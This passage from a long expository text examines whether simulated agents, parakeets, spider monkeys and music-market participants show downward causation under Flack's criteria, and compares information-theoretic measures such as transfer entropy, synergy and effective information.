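| 0.01 | 100 steps | Agreement by steps 1,000–2,000 | Similar by step 500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | Agreement, renewed diversity, agreement | Consensus after 10,000 steps |
| 0.0001 (run with eight groups) | 10,000 steps | Agreement, renewed diversity, agreement | Consensus by step 55,000 |

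Widler and colleagues call the first regime independent, the second parallel, and the last, which covers the bottom two rows, iterative. In the independent regime, groups can still end up with the same choice by chance. With two groups and two choices, this should happen about half the time.

The average stay, which is 1 divided by the probability of leaving, helps explain the boundary between the parallel and iterative regimes. A group needs a few hundred steps to settle on a choice. If agents stay for only 100 steps, they move on before their group has settled, and the population behaves almost like one large group. If they stay for 10,000 steps, each group settles long before many of its members have left. The iterative regime ends at a probability of leaving between 0.001 and 0.005, depending on the other settings, or an average stay of 200 to 1,000 steps.

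### The run with eight groups

For their causal analysis, Widler and colleagues follow one iterative run with eight groups, one issue and five choices, numbered 0 to 4. Agents ignore members of other groups. Each agent has a 0.0001 chance of leaving its group at each step, so about one agent in the whole population leaves every four steps.

By step 200, each group has largely settled on a choice. In the first group, choice 1 has disappeared by step 100, and by step 200 the members are clearly converging on choice 4. The researchers interpret this as local downward causation. As the barrier rises, an agent must sample more of its group-mates' opinions before changing its own. The larger sample better reflects the group, so the agent ends up with the group's most common choice.

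At this point choice 4 is the most common overall, but several groups prefer something else. Between steps 200 and 22,400, the groups become more diverse internally and more like one another, and by the end of this period all of them have switched or are switching to choice 4. Widler and colleagues attribute this to global downward causation, in which the stable global distribution "compels labels to align" with it ("labels" are groups). In the last phase, the agents within each group converge again, and by step 55,000 all 2,500 agents prefer choice 4.

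The size of choice 4's lead at step 200 is unclear. The text says that only two of the eight groups preferred it, but then refers to "four divergent labels", one of which is also in the list of those two groups. If the groups were equal in size and only two preferred choice 4, the other six would have been spread over four choices, so at least one of those choices would have tied with it or beaten it. A stable global lead would fit better with four groups preferring choice 4 and four diverging.

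### Could migration alone align the groups?

Suppose that at step 200 four groups are unanimous for choice 4, and the other four are each unanimous for a different one of the remaining choices. Suppose also that every agent's opinion is then fixed but migration continues, with leavers joining any of the eight groups at random. By step 22,400, about 89 per cent of agents would have left their original group at least once, so each group would be close to a random sample of the population.

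| | Step 200 | Step 22,400, opinions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Average diversity index | 0 | 0.85 |
| Groups in which choice 4 leads | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

This reproduces the main pattern of the second phase, in which the groups become more diverse internally and more similar to one another, and all of them switch to the global favourite. In the frozen version, the last group switches at about step 13,200. Mixing makes each group resemble the whole population, although no agent has tuned to anything.

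In the real model, opinions are not frozen. A migrant who arrives early in a unanimous group has a low barrier and soon adopts the group's choice. Influence within groups therefore works against global alignment at first, which may be why the real groups take until step 22,400 to align. Widler and colleagues similarly describe local downward causation as a pressure that the global kind has to overcome. They also give migration a central role, arguing that stubborn agents moving between groups bring the groups into line.

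They also report that the global distribution changes only marginally in the second phase, which suggests that much of the alignment is due to mixing. If so, roughly as many agents must have given up each choice as adopted it. Switches in opposite directions could cancel out, but agents moving without switching would give the same result.

One could separate the two explanations by saving the population's state at step 200 and continuing from it twice, once with the normal rules and once with opinions frozen. Any difference between the runs would come from influence. The difference should be largest in the last phase, because migration alone can't make a divided population unanimous.

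### Do the agents tune to an aggregate?

The case for tuning is better within groups. An agent's strengths work like a running poll of its group-mates. If a group of about 312 is split 60 to 40 between two choices, a single statement favours the majority choice 60 per cent of the time, while most statements in a random sample of 25 favour it 85 per cent of the time. The agent acts on this poll by preferring whichever choice is ahead. In Flack's terms, that looks like endogenous coarse-graining followed by tuning.

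The speed of local agreement also suggests that polling matters. In the voter model, each agent copies the last group-mate it heard. For 312 agents evenly split over five choices, each hearing from a group-mate once in eight steps, the standard formula gives an average of about 2,200 steps to reach consensus. The simulated groups take a few hundred. The simulation fixes how often agents meet, so more frequent meetings can't explain the gap. Running it with copying instead of polling would show how much of the difference comes from the polls.

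The poll never drops old answers, so a statement from step 10 counts as much as one from step 10,000. When the group changes, the agent's estimate lags further and further behind, as the bakers' average would if its window kept growing. A higher barrier therefore makes the estimate less noisy but also less up to date, and Widler and colleagues discuss only the reduction in noise.

The other complication is that, under the Bayesian interpretation, the agent uses other agents' statements to estimate which choice is best. It estimates what the group thinks and responds to it in a single step, whereas the bakers do so in separate steps. One could separate the two steps by adding a published count of the group's opinions to the model and setting how much weight the agents give it.

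The case for tuning is much weaker at the global level. In the run with eight groups, agents ignore members of other groups. An agent that has just left its group hears from everyone, but only for about ten steps, and each statement adds just 1 to strengths already in the thousands. No agent can therefore learn much about the population directly. Widler and colleagues write that the group tunes to the global distribution, but a group in this model has no estimate apart from its members' counts. Once migration has mixed the groups, an agent that samples its group-mates is indirectly sampling the population, so in the last phase the agents could be tuning to something close to the global distribution.

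### Checking the criteria

The evidence on prediction is encouraging but comes from only one case. In that case, the global favourite at step 200 is the choice that every agent holds at step 55,000. With five choices, this would happen by luck one time in five. Widler and colleagues ran ten simulations for each combination of settings, so they could have counted how often the early favourite won and checked whether it won less often when its lead was small.

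They did not test robustness to small perturbations. Their version of the criterion requires only that the aggregate is stable and changes more slowly than the level below. Migration doesn't count as a perturbation of the global distribution, because an agent that changes groups keeps its opinion and the totals stay the same. A direct test would be to switch the opinions of 25 agents, or 1 per cent, at step 200 and see whether the same choice still wins.

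Because all the agents follow the same rule, the model meets the criterion of near-universal use within groups by design, provided that an agent's counts qualify as an estimate of the aggregate. The model is therefore a poor test of how a population comes to meet the criterion. It can't show a few agents beginning to tune and others following, which is how the bakers got from apparent to effective downward causation.

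A simulation's greatest advantage over the macaque records is in testing agreement, because each agent's counts can be read directly. Widler and colleagues show the average strengths and their spread for one group during the first phase. Their main measure, the diversity index, uses only the agents' preferred choices. Two agents can prefer the same choice even if one barely favors it and the other has heard nothing else, so the index can reach 0 while their estimates still differ. Comparing the proportions in the agents' counts over time would test agreement properly.

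The final criterion is a rise in mutual information. Widler and colleagues report "a significant increase in mutual information" when the groups align, but they give no value, formula or estimation method. When they explain their analysis, they describe only the diversity index and the cosine similarity. They describe the supplementary material as a full protocol for the model and results for the other settings. They therefore appear to have inferred the increase from the groups' convergence rather than calculated it.

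That inference is unsafe. The global favourite in this run stays the same from step 200 onwards, so it shares 0 bits of information with anything else in the run, as with the voters who had settled on yes. In the frozen example, the information that an agent's group gives about the agent's choice falls from 2 bits at step 200, when every group is unanimous, to about 0.03 bits at step 22,400. This isn't Flack's measure, but it shows that groups can align while one kind of mutual information between levels almost disappears.

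Testing Flack's criterion would require comparing an agent's choice with the global favourite across many runs, and ten would be far too few. With ten runs and five possible values for each variable, the approximate formula for sampling bias gives about 1.15 bits of mutual information from chance alone, out of a maximum of 2.32 bits. With 1,000 runs the bias would be about 0.01 bits. To rule out mixing as the explanation, one could compare the result with the same calculation for runs in which opinions are frozen after step 200. Mixing moves agents without changing their choices or the global favourite, so the mutual information in those runs would stay at its step 200 value.

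The published results don't show that the simulated population meets all five criteria. The agents within a group probably do tune to its distribution of opinion, at least in the apparent sense. Whether the downward causation becomes effective depends on calculations that the model makes possible but that Widler and colleagues don't report.

### What the model leaves out

Widler and colleagues say their conclusions need empirical validation and a more rigorous mathematical analysis of stability and convergence. They describe the model as a closed system in which every agent has a single identity and interacts in the same way, with no media or institutions. They suggest adding top-down sources of information, different levels of trust and multiple identities.

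Also, no choice in the model is objectively better than another. The initial strengths are random, and after that only other agents' statements change them. The environment (E in Flack's notation) plays no part, so the agents construct the aggregate entirely among themselves. This simplifies the mutual information test, because there is no common cause outside the population to control for. But it also means the model can't test Flack's further requirement of accuracy.

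It also weakens one of the researchers' political conclusions. They call the slow consensus of the iterative regime "informed" and suggest that it may benefit democracies because more information goes into the result. For the simulated agents, no choice is better than any other, so a slow consensus can't be more correct than a fast one. To test the idea, one could make a single choice correct, give the agents weak private evidence for it, and compare how often they find it in each regime.

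Widler and colleagues' explanation of polarisation is also a hypothesis. In their model, all groups are exposed to the same global distribution, and any steady migration between them eventually leads to consensus. They suggest that real societies may fail to agree because different communities see different majorities. If 45 per cent of a country backs one policy and 35 per cent another, a community that ignores a third of the first policy's supporters will see the second ahead by 35 to 30. Its members could all tune closely to what they see and still move away from the rest of the country. Flack's agreement criterion would then hold within each community but fail across the country.

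The study first appeared in April 2025. A later version is a chapter in Keijzer, Lorenz and Bojanowski's *Computational Social Science of Social Cohesion and Polarization* (2026). The chapter's abstract still attributes consensus in all three regimes to downward causation. The groups never converge in the independent regime, so consensus there can only mean consensus within each group.

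## Do animals and people respond to the state of the whole group?

All five criteria presuppose tuning. The rules of a simulation show what its agents respond to, but researchers studying real animals must infer this from behaviour. An animal may need much less information than it seems to use. A bird that has lost ten fights in a row might become timid with everyone. A bird that remembers how it fared against each opponent might attack only those it usually beats. Either bird's behaviour would fit the group's ranking, even if the bird knew nothing about fights between others.

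Evidence of tuning therefore has to rule out explanations based on an animal's overall record or its memory of individual opponents. Some experimenters reverse the apparent outcome of a fight and let uninvolved animals observe it. If the animals pay more attention when the outcome contradicts the ranking, they presumably know something about the ranks of others. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, value these experiments but point out that they are time-consuming and possible only in species whose fights researchers can easily fake. Attention alone also doesn't show tuning, which requires the animal to change what it does.

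### Parakeets that had just met

Hobson and DeDeo (2015), in *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, looked for tuning in records of ordinary aggression. They formed two groups of monk parakeets, small South American parrots, with 21 and 19 birds, in an outdoor pen in Florida. Few of the birds had lived together before. Over 24 days, observers recorded one bird driving another from its perch 1,013 times in the first group and 1,360 times in the second. The main analysis leaves out one bird from the second group because most of the aggression against her seemed to be a reaction to her repeated, unwanted advances.

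Hobson and DeDeo ranked the birds by eigenvector centrality, one of the scores that Brush and colleagues compared for the macaques. If tᵢⱼ is the share of bird i's aggression that goes to bird j, the scores v satisfy

vⱼ = Σ vᵢtᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over every bird i. A high score means a low rank, because it goes to a bird that receives a lot of aggression from others that are themselves low in rank. Suppose Ada divides her attacks equally between Bea and Cleo, Bea directs 90 per cent of hers at Cleo and 10 per cent at Ada, and Cleo divides hers equally between Ada and Bea. Their scores are then in the ratio 0.58 to 0.79 to 1, so Ada ranks first and Cleo last.

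Any ranking implies some pattern in who attacks whom, so Hobson and DeDeo needed to know how much pattern to expect from the ranking alone. They generated random networks of attacks that had, on average, the same scores as the real birds and the same total aggression for each bird, but no other structure. These networks can still vary a lot, because a network of 21 birds consists of 420 separate attack counts, and 20 numbers are enough to fix the scores.

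In the first six days, aggression in both groups looked like that in the random networks. In the next six, birds in the first group attacked those one to five ranks below them 49 per cent more than expected, and birds in the second group did so 60 per cent more. The excess then stayed at about 60 per cent in the second group, while in the first group the rate of these attacks rose to more than twice that expected. Birds in both groups also tended not to attack those far below them in rank. Neither body size nor physical closeness explained the pattern. Weight, wing length and beak size did not predict rank, and birds of similar rank did not reliably perch near one another.

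Hobson and DeDeo compared two ways a bird might work out the ranking. In the "magnitude pathway", the bird tracks how much aggression each of the others receives and from how many attackers. Multiplying these two numbers gives the simpler of the macaque power indices, with attacks in place of signals. In the "motif pathway", the bird follows chains of aggression. If Ada attacks Bea, Bea attacks Cleo and Cleo attacks Dot, then Ada could infer that Dot ranks far below her, even if the two have never fought.

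Ranks based on magnitude explained why the birds avoided attacking those far below them, but explained little of why they preferred to attack near neighbours in rank. In the random networks, a bird attacked those at the end of a chain more than it attacked others on average. The real birds attacked them less than average when the chain had three or more steps, and this effect grew after the first week. Hobson and DeDeo conclude that the birds probably use both kinds of information, and that chains explain more of their behaviour.

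The result for chains is not fully independent of the result for ranks. If birds mostly attack those a few ranks below them, a chain of three attacks might lead nine ranks down, where the first bird rarely attacks anyone. Chains would then predict avoidance even if no bird had ever kept track of them. Memory of individual opponents could also explain why birds prefer to attack those close in rank. A bird can ignore an opponent that always gives way, but has to keep driving off one that sometimes stands its ground. Comparison with the random networks cannot rule this out, because those networks involve no memory. A stronger test would use the order of events to check whether Ada treats Dot differently after having a chance to see Cleo attack Dot.

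### Aggression in 85 species

Hobson and DeDeo later worked with Dan Mønster to look for similar patterns in existing records of 172 groups from 85 species. Their final version appeared in 2021. They describe each group by two numbers, focus and position. An earlier version, *Strategic heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018), defines focus for a group of N animals as

F = 1 − Var / [N(2N − 1)/6].

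Var is the variance of the distance in rank between aggressor and target, with each distance weighted by the average aggression between animals that far apart. Focus is 0 if rank makes no difference and 1 if all aggression covers the same distance. In a group of ten where every animal attacks each lower-ranked one equally often, the variance is 6.67 and the focus is 0.79. Position measures how far below the aggressor its targets rank, from near 0 if animals attack those just below them to near 1 if they attack those far below.

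The researchers then simulated what each group would look like if its members attacked lower-ranked animals indiscriminately, with varying numbers of random mistakes. This pattern, which they call the downward heuristic, could account for 133 of the groups (77 per cent). In another 13 per cent, animals concentrated their attacks on those just below them (close competitors), and in 9 per cent on those far below them (bullying). One group fitted none of the three patterns.

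To find out how much an animal must know to produce these patterns, Hobson and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each animal responded only to its own record of wins and losses. Most of these groups followed the downward heuristic. With realistic settings, the close-competitors pattern appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of groups and bullying in at most 2.3 per cent.

For most real groups, an animal's own record is enough to explain the pattern, and the data provide no evidence of tuning. Something else is probably needed to explain the 38 groups with more complex patterns. This could be memory of individual opponents rather than knowledge of the group, because the simulated animals could not tell one opponent from another. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the presence of information in a group from its intentional use. The records also show who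 won each fight but not who started it, so the pattern of wins may differ from the pattern of animals' choices about whom to fight.

Groups of the same species sometimes followed different patterns, which suggests that circumstances matter. Smit and Robbins (2025), in *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas*, conclude that patterns of aggression depend partly on the social environment and on what individual animals need, since needier animals may take greater risks. If so, two groups could differ in aggression even if their members know the same amount about rank.

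### Removing and returning parakeets

Comparisons between groups cannot show whether a single group changes its dominance pattern. To test this, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, experimented on captive monk parakeets. They removed one bird at a time, chosen by rank, and returned it after eight days. They classified each group's aggression over three-day periods.

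| Group | Birds | Periods | Birds removed and returned | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 3 | None | Bullying throughout |
| 2021, before the experiment | 22, then 20 | 10 | None | Downward throughout |
| 2021, during the experiment | 20 | 12 | 3 top-ranked | 6 downward, 6 bullying |
| 2022, first group | 11 | 26 | 3 top-ranked, 3 lower | 9 downward, 11 close competitors, 6 bullying |
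| 2022, second group | 11 | 26 | 3 top-ranked, 3 lower | 10 downward, 6 close competitors, 10 bullying |

The clearest result was that the group showed the bullying pattern in eight of nine cases after a top-ranked bird returned. Groups switched from the downward heuristic to bullying more often at these moments than when the researchers shuffled the order of the periods. After a lower-ranked bird was removed or returned, groups most often followed the downward heuristic.

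Van der Marel and colleagues also write that patterns often shifted after these disturbances but remained stable without them. Patterns did remain stable in the groups they left alone, but in the two groups of 2022 they changed just as often without a disturbance as with one. The pattern changed in 12 of the 24 cases where a removal or return separated two successive periods, and in 13 of the 26 cases where nothing did. Some of those 13 changes may have been delayed effects of earlier disturbances. Still, the experiment gives better evidence about which pattern follows a disturbance than about whether disturbances make a change more likely. The undisturbed groups were also about twice as large, which might have made their patterns steadier.

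The bullying pattern might come largely from the treatment of one bird. Returned birds received an average of 533 attacks in three days, roughly a third of all the aggression in the group, compared with 218 for birds of similar rank in the period before. A formerly top-ranked bird went from giving most of the aggression in its encounters to receiving most of it, which would put it near the bottom of the new ranking. If most of the group then attacks that bird, those attacks count as aggression directed far down the hierarchy, even though the others may only have been keeping a former rival subordinate. Recalculating the pattern without the returned bird would show whether the rest had also changed how they treated one another.

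Even so, the researchers chose which bird to remove and when, in a random order, so the response to a top-ranked bird's return is less likely than in an observational study to reflect some other change in conditions. Comparing removals with returns is less reliable, because the team trapped the whole group on removal days but handled only the returning bird on return days. Comparing top-ranked birds with lower-ranked ones avoids this problem, because both were handled the same way.

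The experiment also helps to rule out fixed traits as the basis of rank. An earlier analysis of the same removals found that birds did not regain their old positions after eight days in a cage, which presumably changed neither their size nor their character much. Rank in these groups therefore seems to depend on recent interactions. The experiment does not settle whether the birds estimate rank, because the removals changed the group's membership along with anything its members might have known about the ranking. The removal of the macaques that policed fights had the same problem.

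### Spider monkeys and the problem of agreement

Spider monkey groups split into subgroups that form, merge and break up over the course of a day. The aggregate property here is the distribution of subgroup sizes. Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues followed 47 spider monkeys in Yucatán, Mexico, for two years, and recorded every 20 minutes which ones were in the subgroup they were watching. From the 5,780 records, they estimated how much one monkey's presence or absence changed the chance that another would be there 20 minutes later. Each monkey had 20 to 30 such links, out of a possible 46.

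They then simulated monkeys that add up these influences. If the total exceeds a threshold U, the monkey joins the subgroup or stays in it. If the total falls below a second, negative threshold, the monkey leaves. Between the two thresholds, it carries on as before. Simulated subgroups matched the real sizes only when U was 0.4 or more. Since most single influences were below 0.05, a typical monkey would need at least eight of them to reach U. Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that monkeys use information from many group members to decide whether to stay.

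The match has a simpler explanation. Each simulated sequence starts from a real subgroup, and monkeys that do not reach a threshold stay as they are. When U is high, few monkeys change, so the simulated subgroups remain close to the real ones they started from. The match is about as good at much higher thresholds, where monkeys hardly influence one another. The links between pairs also may not reflect influence, because two monkeys may both stay in a tree because it still has fruit.

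Even if the monkeys do respond to many of their companions, they could have very different impressions of the subgroup. Monkeys influenced others of their own sex more, and many of the links between the sexes were repulsive, so that one monkey's absence made the other more likely to be there. A subgroup that attracts a male might therefore put off a female. This would not necessarily violate Flack's agreement criterion, because the two monkeys might agree about who is present but want different company. However, each link combines a monkey's estimate and its response in one number, so the links cannot show whether the monkeys disagree about who is present or only respond differently.

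Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues discuss convergence of estimates as part of their theory but do not measure it. A test could begin with the links they have already calculated. If monkeys follow companions that know where the fruit is, as earlier work on the species suggests, most of them should give extra weight to the same few well-informed animals. If each monkey favours different companions, there is little sign of a shared estimate.

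### False counts in a music market

With people, researchers can manipulate the estimate directly. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others were divided at random among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Showing the counts widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

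These counts were true, so a song's popularity and people's beliefs about it changed together. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, separated the two in a second market with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they inverted the counts in some worlds, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real as new participants downloaded what seemed to be hits. But the very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

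In Flack's terms, the number of downloads is the aggregate property, and participants estimate it from the displayed count. The inversion changed their estimate but not the past downloads, much like giving the baker a false figure for the average price. Since people's choices changed, they must have been responding to what they believed about the group rather than to its real preferences. This is an interpretation, as Salganik and Watts were studying self-fulfilling prophecies, nine years before Flack published the criteria. Their later account, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009), presents such experiments as a way to learn how individual behaviour produces collective outcomes, which is mainly a question about upward effects.

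A participant might also click on the song at the top of a list without thinking about popularity, which would be simple feedback. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the first market and found that a song's place on the page accounted for part of the influence. But some participants in that market saw the songs in random order with counts beside them, and the counts still made success more unequal and less predictable, so the counts themselves seem to matter.

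Krumme and colleagues also found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. The tuning is therefore limited to the first decision. It also seems to be informational, meaning that people use the counts to decide what is worth their time rather than to fit in. This may help explain why the best songs recovered, since anyone who tried them would judge them by how they sounded.

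*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another way a false lead can disappear. Many people choose the popular option, but a substantial minority resist and choose the best one. Their choices give others a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

A much smaller falsehood can also affect people on a website that wasn't built for an experiment. Lev Muchnik and co-workers took more than 100,000 comments on a site where users rate one another's posts, and gave a random selection of them a false first vote. According to the summary in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments given a false positive vote later received more positive votes than untouched ones. Those given a false negative vote received more negative votes but also more positive ones, so their overall score did not differ significantly from that of untouched comments.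 Users evidently responded to a comment's score without simply copying it.

### Which criteria do the studies reach?

The table leaves out the cross-species comparison, which bears on tuning but does not test any of the five criteria.

| | New parakeet groups | Parakeet removals | Spider monkeys | Music markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Plausible | Plausible | Uncertain | Shown by experiment |
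| Prediction | Rank matches behaviour in the same weeks | Old rank does not predict rank after an absence | Not tested for subgroup sizes | Partial, as false counts often came true |
| Robustness | Not tested | Only a large disturbance tested | Not tested | Only a large disturbance tested |
| Near-universal use | Group averages only | Group averages only | Many links, but unclear influence | Averages only |
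| Agreement | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Everyone in a world sees the same counts |
| Rising mutual information | Not calculated, but aggression came to follow rank more closely | Not calculated | Not calculated between levels | Not calculated |

The music markets are the only case where researchers have shown tuning by changing only people's estimates of the group's state. That is enough for apparent downward causation, even though the false counts made those estimates wrong. The parakeets probably meet the same standard, although memory of individual opponents remains a serious alternative explanation.

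None of the studies shows effective downward causation. The new parakeet groups come closest to showing the rise in mutual information, because their aggression became more closely related to rank than the scores alone required. Applying Flack's measure would require calculating the information in bits, repeating the experiment with many more than two groups, and examining individual birds. The bird that Hobson and DeDeo left out strongly affected her group's results, so an average could easily hide others that ignore rank.

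Agreement in the music markets is high because the website does the counting and shows everyone in a world the same result. Participants don't need to reach a common estimate through their own observations. As worded, Flack's criterion requires only that components largely agree, so the markets may meet it. But they are a weaker example of endogenous coarse-graining than the macaques, which have to form their estimates from signals they receive or observe.

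It is harder to establish that nearly everyone uses the counts. Someone who avoids a song because it is popular is using the count, but may end up with the same obscure song as someone who ignores it. Each participant saw only one set of counts, so the experiments cannot show what that person would have done with a different set. An experiment could show the same people true and false counts for many different sets of songs and record how many people change what they try.

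## Do other measures of downward causation agree with these criteria?

Researchers have proposed several other measures of how a whole affects its parts, and these can give quite different results from Flack's criteria and from one another for the same group. Most of them need only a record of what the parts and the whole did, or a rule for how the system changes, so they also apply to systems whose parts don't estimate anything.

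### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one variable's past improves a prediction of another's future, beyond what the other's own past gives. For an aggregate S and a component with behaviour Mᵢ, the simplest version is

T(S→Mᵢ) = I(Mᵢ′; S | Mᵢ),

where the prime marks the next step. Unlike ordinary mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, so a researcher can compare the downward flow from S to Mᵢ with the upward flow from Mᵢ to S.

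Suppose the three voters toss coins and then all adopt the majority opinion. A voter's own vote leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about her next vote, and the majority removes all of it, so the downward transfer entropy is 0.81 bits. If instead one random voter copies another, it falls to 0.04 bits. The majority still gives some information about the votes that a voter might copy, so the downward transfer entropy can be positive even if nobody looks at the majority.

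Walker, Cisneros and Davies (2012), in *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation*, applied the measure to 1,000 simulated populations. Each one changes from generation to generation according to

xᵢ′ = (1 − ε) fᵢ(xᵢ) + εm.

Here xᵢ is the size of a population, fᵢ is the size it would reach by itself under logistic growth, and m is the average of fᵢ over all the populations. When ε is 0, the populations are independent and each fluctuates chaotically. When ε is 1, they all follow the average. The researchers recorded 10,000 generations and compared the average population size with the size of one population chosen at random.

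At ε = 0.075 the populations formed clusters, and the two flows were nearly equal. At 0.1 the order disappeared. From 0.2 upwards, the downward flow was larger whenever the populations behaved collectively without being synchronised. At 0.3, and again from 0.7, they were fully synchronised and both flows were 0. The growth rates differ slightly, so the populations can't match exactly unless ε is 1. "Synchronised" therefore presumably means any differences were too small to affect the calculation.

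Walker and colleagues suggest that a similar switch from upward to downward flow marks major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. This resembles Flack's idea of new levels of organisation. But the average enters the simulated populations' equations directly, and the populations don't estimate it, so in Flack's terms this is simple feedback. Walker and colleagues also argue that the whole can drive its parts when each part responds only to its neighbours and the average isn't in the equations. A downward flow in such a system would be like the 0.04 bits among the copying voters. Kim and colleagues likewise caution that transfer entropy doesn't necessarily imply a causal interaction.

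### Downward flow in simulated hearts

In atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, electrical waves can form spirals. Some cardiologists suspect that the centres of these spirals, called rotors, keep the disorder going, but treatments that target rotors have had mixed results. Ashikaga and James (2018), in *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation*, tested the idea on 1,000 simulated hearts, each a flat sheet of tissue 12.7 cm wide. They divided each sheet into a grid of 128 by 128 points and stimulated it at 40 random places to produce spirals.

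They then coarse-grained each sheet by averaging the voltage over blocks of four points, which gave a 64 by 64 grid, and repeated this until the grid was 8 by 8. They measured downward flow as the transfer entropy from a block's average to each of its four members, and upward flow as the transfer entropy from each member to the average. Overall, the downward flow was smaller than the upward flow, and both shrank as the grid became coarser.

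Ashikaga and James expected hearts with more rotors to have more downward flow. At the finest scale, these hearts did, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25), so the number of rotors accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in flow. The correlation fell at each coarser scale, to 0.15, 0.09 and −0.14. Ashikaga and James conclude that these results contradict the idea that rotors drive the disorder.

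That conclusion depends on whether block averages capture a rotor's influence. At the finest scale, a block is about 2 mm wide, far smaller than a spiral wave. Even the coarsest comparison is between patches 16 mm and 8 mm wide, not between the whole sheet and a point. The result is better evidence about the flow between neighbouring scales than about the effect of the whole pattern on individual cells.

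For Flack's purposes, the important result is that there was any downward flow. Each point in the model exchanges current only with adjacent points, and no point estimates anything. A block's average helps to predict a point because the average includes some of that point's neighbours.

### Synergy

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define downward causation in terms of synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. In the basic version, an aggregate exerts downward causation if it predicts something about a component's future that no single component predicts.

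For example, let A and B each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let A's next state be the parity of A + B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only that A is 1 doesn't help predict its next state, which will be 0 if B is 1 and 1 if B is 0. Knowing only B doesn't help either. A and B together determine the next state, so the whole gives 1 bit of information about it and each part alone gives none. If A's next state were instead a copy of B, B alone would give the full bit and there would be no synergy.

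In the parity example, the transfer entropy from B to A is also 1 bit, because the calculation takes A's own state as known. An effect that depends on two variables can therefore be counted as the effect of one. To check for this, Ashikaga and James repeated their calculation with a version that removes such combined effects, called synergy. The results were identical, so they concluded that the hearts they studied had no synergy. However, they checked only one example, with each signal reduced to excited or resting, and tested only for synergy between a source and the target's own past.

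Calculating synergy exactly is difficult in large systems because there are so many ways for the parts to share information. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a simpler test:

Δ = maxⱼ [I(S; Mⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Mᵢ; Mⱼ′)].

The measure Δ is calculated by taking, for each component j, the information that the aggregate gives about j's next state and subtracting the sum of the information that each component gives about it separately. Δ is the largest of these differences. A positive value is enough to establish downward causation under the definition that Δ is based on, but a negative value is inconclusive, because information that several components share is subtracted more than once.

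In the parity example, Δ is 1 bit. For voters who toss coins and then adopt the majority, the majority gives 1 bit about a voter's next vote and each of the three current votes gives 0.19 bits, so Δ is 0.43 bits. For voters who copy one another, Δ is −0.20 bits. In this small group, the test is positive when voters respond to the majority but not when they copy one another, a distinction ordinary mutual information can't make.

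But synergy can involve only a few components. In a population of 1,000, a component that responds to the parity of two neighbours would also pass. Rosas and colleagues allow for a stricter test, in which the aggregate must predict something that no pair of components, or no group of some larger size, can predict. The parity of two neighbours would fail because the pair itself predicts everything that its parity does.

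### Synergy in a macaque's brain and a simulated flock

Rosas and colleagues also applied their theory to recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for things. They trained a program to predict the position of the animal's wrist from the electrodes, and treated this prediction as the aggregate. Their main test was for emergence, not downward causation:

Ψ = I(S; S′) − Σᵢ I(Mᵢ; S′).

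If Ψ is positive, the aggregate predicts its own future in a way that no single electrode does. Ψ was about 1.28 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 200 milliseconds.

In the same data, there seems to have been very little downward causation on single electrodes. The aggregate's mutual information with any electrode's next signal was at most 0.049. Δ is calculated by subtracting from this quantity, so it was also at most 0.049, or about 4 per cent of Ψ. In a test on the Game of Life, with the types of moving pattern on the board as the aggregate, the corresponding limit was 0.009. Rosas and colleagues call a whole "causally decoupled" if it predicts its own future but not that of any part. In both cases the aggregate was nearly decoupled from single components, whereas Flack's mutual information criterion requires a closer link. There is also no evidence that the macaque's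 neurons used the researchers' prediction.

In a simulated flock of ten birds, Ψ was positive only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. Without any avoidance, the birds circled in an orderly way and the centre of the flock was highly predictable. But single birds also predicted it well, and Ψ was negative because they supplied much of the same information.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back the shared information. With n components, the simplest correction is

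Ψ + (n − 1)R,

where R is the information about S′ that all the components share. If three voters are unanimous, across many groups that are equally likely to settle on yes or no, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits and R is 1 bit. The corrected value is exactly 0. The correction removes the misleading negative number, but it can't make a unanimous group synergistic, because any one vote already reveals everything that the majority does.

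### Effective information

Transfer entropy and synergy usually depend on the states a system happens to visit, whereas effective information depends on what the system would do from every possible state. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's state and its next state when an experimenter sets the first state at random, with every state equally likely. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used effective information in 2013 to define causal emergence, which occurs when a coarse-grained description of a system has more effective information than the detailed one.

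Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, adapts an example from Hoel. A system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always stays there. The effective information is 0.54 bits, or 18 per cent of the maximum of 3 bits. If we group the first seven states into one, the system has two states and always stays in the one it is in. The effective information is then 1 bit, the maximum for two states.

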